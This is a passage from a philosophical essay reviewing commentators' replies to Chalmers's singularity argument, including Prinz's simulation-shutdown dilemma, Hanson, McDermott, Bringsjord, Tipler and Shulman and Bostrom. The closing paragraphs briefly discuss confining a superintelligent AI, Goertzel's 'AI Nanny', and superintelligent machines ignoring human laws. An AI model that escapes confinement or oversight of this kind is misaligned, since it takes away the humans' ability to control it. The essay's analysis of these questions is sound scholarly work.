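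Awret's one-sentence summary overstates Prinz's claims twice. Awret says that if we are not uploads, the singularity "will not materialize", where Prinz says only that human life *may* end first. Awret also says that "we have nothing to worry about", where Prinz says "Perhaps not".

That "Perhaps not" may rest on a view about personal identity. Chalmers remarks that Prinz appears to hold a version of the view that the psychologist Susan Blackmore defends in her commentary. On this view, no deep fact makes some future person *me*, so I have no special reason to care about that person's future. Blackmore finds this liberating. If Prinz agrees with her, he has a reason not to dread his own death in a shutdown or a plague. But Blackmore also allows other reasons to care about the future, such as wanting our projects to succeed or caring about other people. The end of the world would stop the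 projects and kill the other people, so even on her view we would have strong reasons to care about it. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view but says that he finds it impossible to stop caring about his own future.

### The other mild sceptics

The economist Robin Hanson accepts all three of Chalmers's premises but complains that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting. IQ scores have been rising by about three points per decade, and economies and cultures have been growing too, so we should expect ordinary growth to produce superintelligence eventually, without any special argument. Chalmers replies that "eventually" isn't soon enough. Three centuries of IQ gains at that rate would add 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but not to AI++. He grants that economic and cultural growth may be more powerful, but says that Hanson gives no argument that it will speed up enough.

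That last remark is a little unfair. Hanson points out that the farming economy doubled about every thousand years and the industrial economy about every fifteen, and that another jump of that size would mean doubling every few months. Two or three past changes of pace are not much to extrapolate from, but Hanson does give an argument. However, his argument still needs a cause for the next jump. If that cause is machines that design better machines, the jump he projects is the same event as Chalmers's explosion.

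Hanson also thinks that conflict between humans and superintelligent machines would be like any conflict between generations. He proposes contracts in which the old pay the young to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers doubts that we would have enough to offer, or that the machines would have much reason to respect our laws. In the first half of Prinz's dilemma, we are the younger generation, and our creators, the older one, settle the conflict by switching us off. Contracts wouldn't help us there, since we can't negotiate with our creators or hold them to a promise.

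Dennett (2012), the third mild sceptic, barely discusses the singularity in *The mystery of David Chalmers*. He calls the target article "a cunningly devised intellectual trap" and is mostly interested in what Chalmers believes about consciousness. Chalmers finds one concrete objection in the paper, that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. He replies that a human-centred measure would still capture something we care about, so an explosion on that measure would matter enormously. The argument might also work for a less human-centred measure.

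Dennett's objection is close to Prinz's doubt about general intelligence, but weaker. A distorted measure can still measure something real, whereas Prinz doubts that there is a single thing to measure. Chalmers's reply therefore works better against Dennett.

Dennett also thinks that our dependence on the internet deserves more attention than the singularity. The AI researcher Drew McDermott says something similar about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replies that a topic can be important even if another is more important, and that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred or so people think hard about it. This is a good answer to a complaint about priorities, but it doesn't answer Prinz, who cites much the same hazards as McDermott as reasons to think that the singularity may never come.

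### Those who reject a premise

Chalmers thinks only three of the seven thorough sceptics engage his arguments in detail. One of them, McDermott, argues that if each generation of AI improves on the last by an exponentially smaller amount, the improvements will add up to a finite limit. Chalmers replies that his definitions rule this out, because each system in his series must exceed its predecessor by at least the fixed amount δ.

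Chalmers is right about the definitions, but they don't guarantee that the improvements will happen. If the gains shrink, a system will eventually be unable to build a successor that is better by δ, and the key premise of the induction is false. Chalmers admits that someone could question that premise, but he objects that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to, and that McDermott ignores the target article's discussion of diminishing returns. He argues there that small differences in design ability tend to lead to much larger differences in the systems designed.

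McDermott also objects that no method of building AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers answers that he needs only a small extension, from AI to AI+, after which he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods. He adds that even if we are near the limit of clever algorithms, speed and numbers might be enough. A being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice. It would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. But some of those five years went on building factories and refining uranium, and faster thinking would not speed up every part of that work.

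All this concerns the proportionality thesis, which ties design ability to intelligence. Chalmers calls it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on this thesis, because he suspects that the success of his argument depends on it. Some came close. Awret reports that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued for diminishing returns in design ability, and McDermott's point about shrinking gains raises the same problem. Prinz's doubt about general intelligence also bears on the thesis, since a proportion requires quantities to compare.

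The philosopher David Thorstad later argued at length against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. One of his objections, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design. A system could become much better at designing AI without becoming much better at anything else, so a rapid rise in design ability wouldn't by itself be a rapid rise in intelligence.

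The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argues instead from the theory of computation. An ordinary computer can do only what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do. Bringsjord argues that such a system can never create one that goes beyond this limit, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. He also argues that humans are already beyond the limit, in which case AI can't even match us.

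Chalmers replies that intelligence and computational class are different things. Mice, apes and Einstein may all be within the Turing limit, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was close to the highest intelligence possible within it. An AI might also get past the limit by manipulating some physical process that no computer can reproduce. If human brains already exploit such a process, engineers could use it too, which is also Chalmers's answer to Penrose. The first of these replies seems decisive against Bringsjord's main argument. The last leaves a worry for Prinz, because if Bringsjord were right about humans, nobody could simulate people like us on an ordinary computer, however large. The simulators would need special hardware, and we couldn't assume that they had vast amounts of it.

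Arkady Plotnitsky, from cultural studies, objects that the brain may be too complex for us to emulate before long, and that evolution may have needed more complexity than we can reproduce. Chalmers replies that his time scale is generous and that he needs to copy little. An emulation has to match the brain's working parts only to within their background noise, and artificial evolution can reach intelligence by a different route from biology's. He admits that he can't prove that artificial evolution is feasible within centuries.

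If Plotnitsky is right, we are probably not in a simulation either, since a civilisation that can't emulate one brain can hardly simulate billions. The thorough sceptics therefore have a way out of the first half of Prinz's dilemma that Chalmers and his allies lack. Like everyone else, they still face the second half.

### Simulations and selection effects

Two other papers share Prinz's way of reasoning, which is to work out what to expect by asking which of many possible observers we are likely to be. In *On singularities and simulations*, Dainton (2012) holds that it is possible, perhaps even probable, that we already live in a virtual world. Like Prinz, he draws on Bostrom's simulation argument, but he also asks whether it is ethical to create simulated lives and what the people who live them can know about their world.

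Chalmers doesn't contest the probability. He disagrees with Dainton about whether a simulated world would contain real tables and chairs. Chalmers thinks it would, while Dainton objects that a simulation has no true space in it, only computations that represent space. Chalmers calls this the best way to resist his view. He replies that relativity and quantum mechanics have already given us reason to doubt that our own space is what it seems, and we didn't conclude that there is no space. We took "space" to mean whatever plays the role of space, and a simulation could contain that. His reply to Prinz is instead about how long a simulated world will last.

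Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom ask what our own evolution can tell us about how hard it is to build AI. They look for evidence that doesn't simply reflect our having been lucky enough to evolve intelligence. Octopuses, for instance, evolved a good deal of intelligence separately from us. We were bound to find that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that octopuses did, so octopuses are some evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily. Chalmers agrees, though he notes that the matter isn't clear-cut.

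Shulman and Bostrom also discuss the self-indication assumption, on which we should favour hypotheses that imply more observers like us. The assumption supports the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more intelligent beings. Chalmers says he is "fairly sympathetic" to the assumption.

That sympathy helps Prinz. Suppose you start 99% confident that nobody runs simulations of people like us, and give 1% to there being 1,000 simulated histories, each as populous as ours, for every unsimulated one. The second hypothesis has 1,001 times as many people in our position. Weighting the hypotheses by those numbers makes the odds 1,001 to 99 in its favour, so your 1% becomes 91%. Anyone who uses the assumption to rescue the evolutionary argument will therefore find it hard to stay confident that we are unsimulated. You might reasonably distrust the assumption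 for this reason, since under it the number of people in our position can outweigh a 99% judgement about what civilisations actually do.

### Inevitably good, or inevitably doomed

The physicist Frank Tipler's title, *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, is nearly the reverse of Prinz's. He argues that a universe that expanded forever would violate quantum mechanics, because its black holes would evaporate. The universe must therefore end in a collapse, which will be consistent with the second law of thermodynamics only if something steers it through an infinite series of carefully arranged contractions. Tipler thinks that only intelligent beings could do this and that no carbon-based life could survive the heat and pressure, so he concludes that the laws of physics require artificial intelligence.

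Chalmers says he lacks the expertise to assess the physics but expects most physicists to reject several of the steps. He also finds two gaps at the end of the argument. Intelligent life that was neither artificial nor carbon-based could do the steering, and nothing Tipler says rules out an AI no more intelligent than a human doing it.

Even if Tipler were right, his argument should give us little comfort. It requires some intelligence to exist at the end of the universe, but that intelligence needn't be ours or descend from us. And if we are simulated, he is reasoning from the simulation's laws, which can't guarantee that the computer stays on. Awret also reports Tipler's view that an intelligence explosion needs honest agents, because good science needs honesty. But honesty doesn't ensure that they would be good in other ways, since an honest scientist could still delete a simulation.

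Most of the symposium's discussion of safety concerned machines we might build. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, would keep a superintelligent AI confined permanently, even if we had reason to think it benign. Chalmers isn't sure he agrees, because somebody will probably build an unconfined one eventually, and it would be better if the first of these were friendly. The first half of Prinz's dilemma concerns our own confinement instead.

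Another of these safety proposals is relevant to both of Prinz's dooms. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggests building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch over us and delay the singularity, perhaps forever. If our creators plan to switch us off when we get close to AI++, a Nanny that kept us well short of it would remove their reason to do so, provided that the Nanny didn't alarm them. Goertzel also wants it to protect us from dangerous technologies such as synthetic biology, which would reduce the risk of our dying out from ordinary causes. Chalmers doubts that anyone could build a Nanny in time, because it would be harder to make than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, somebody would probably have a more intelligent AI that it couldn't control.
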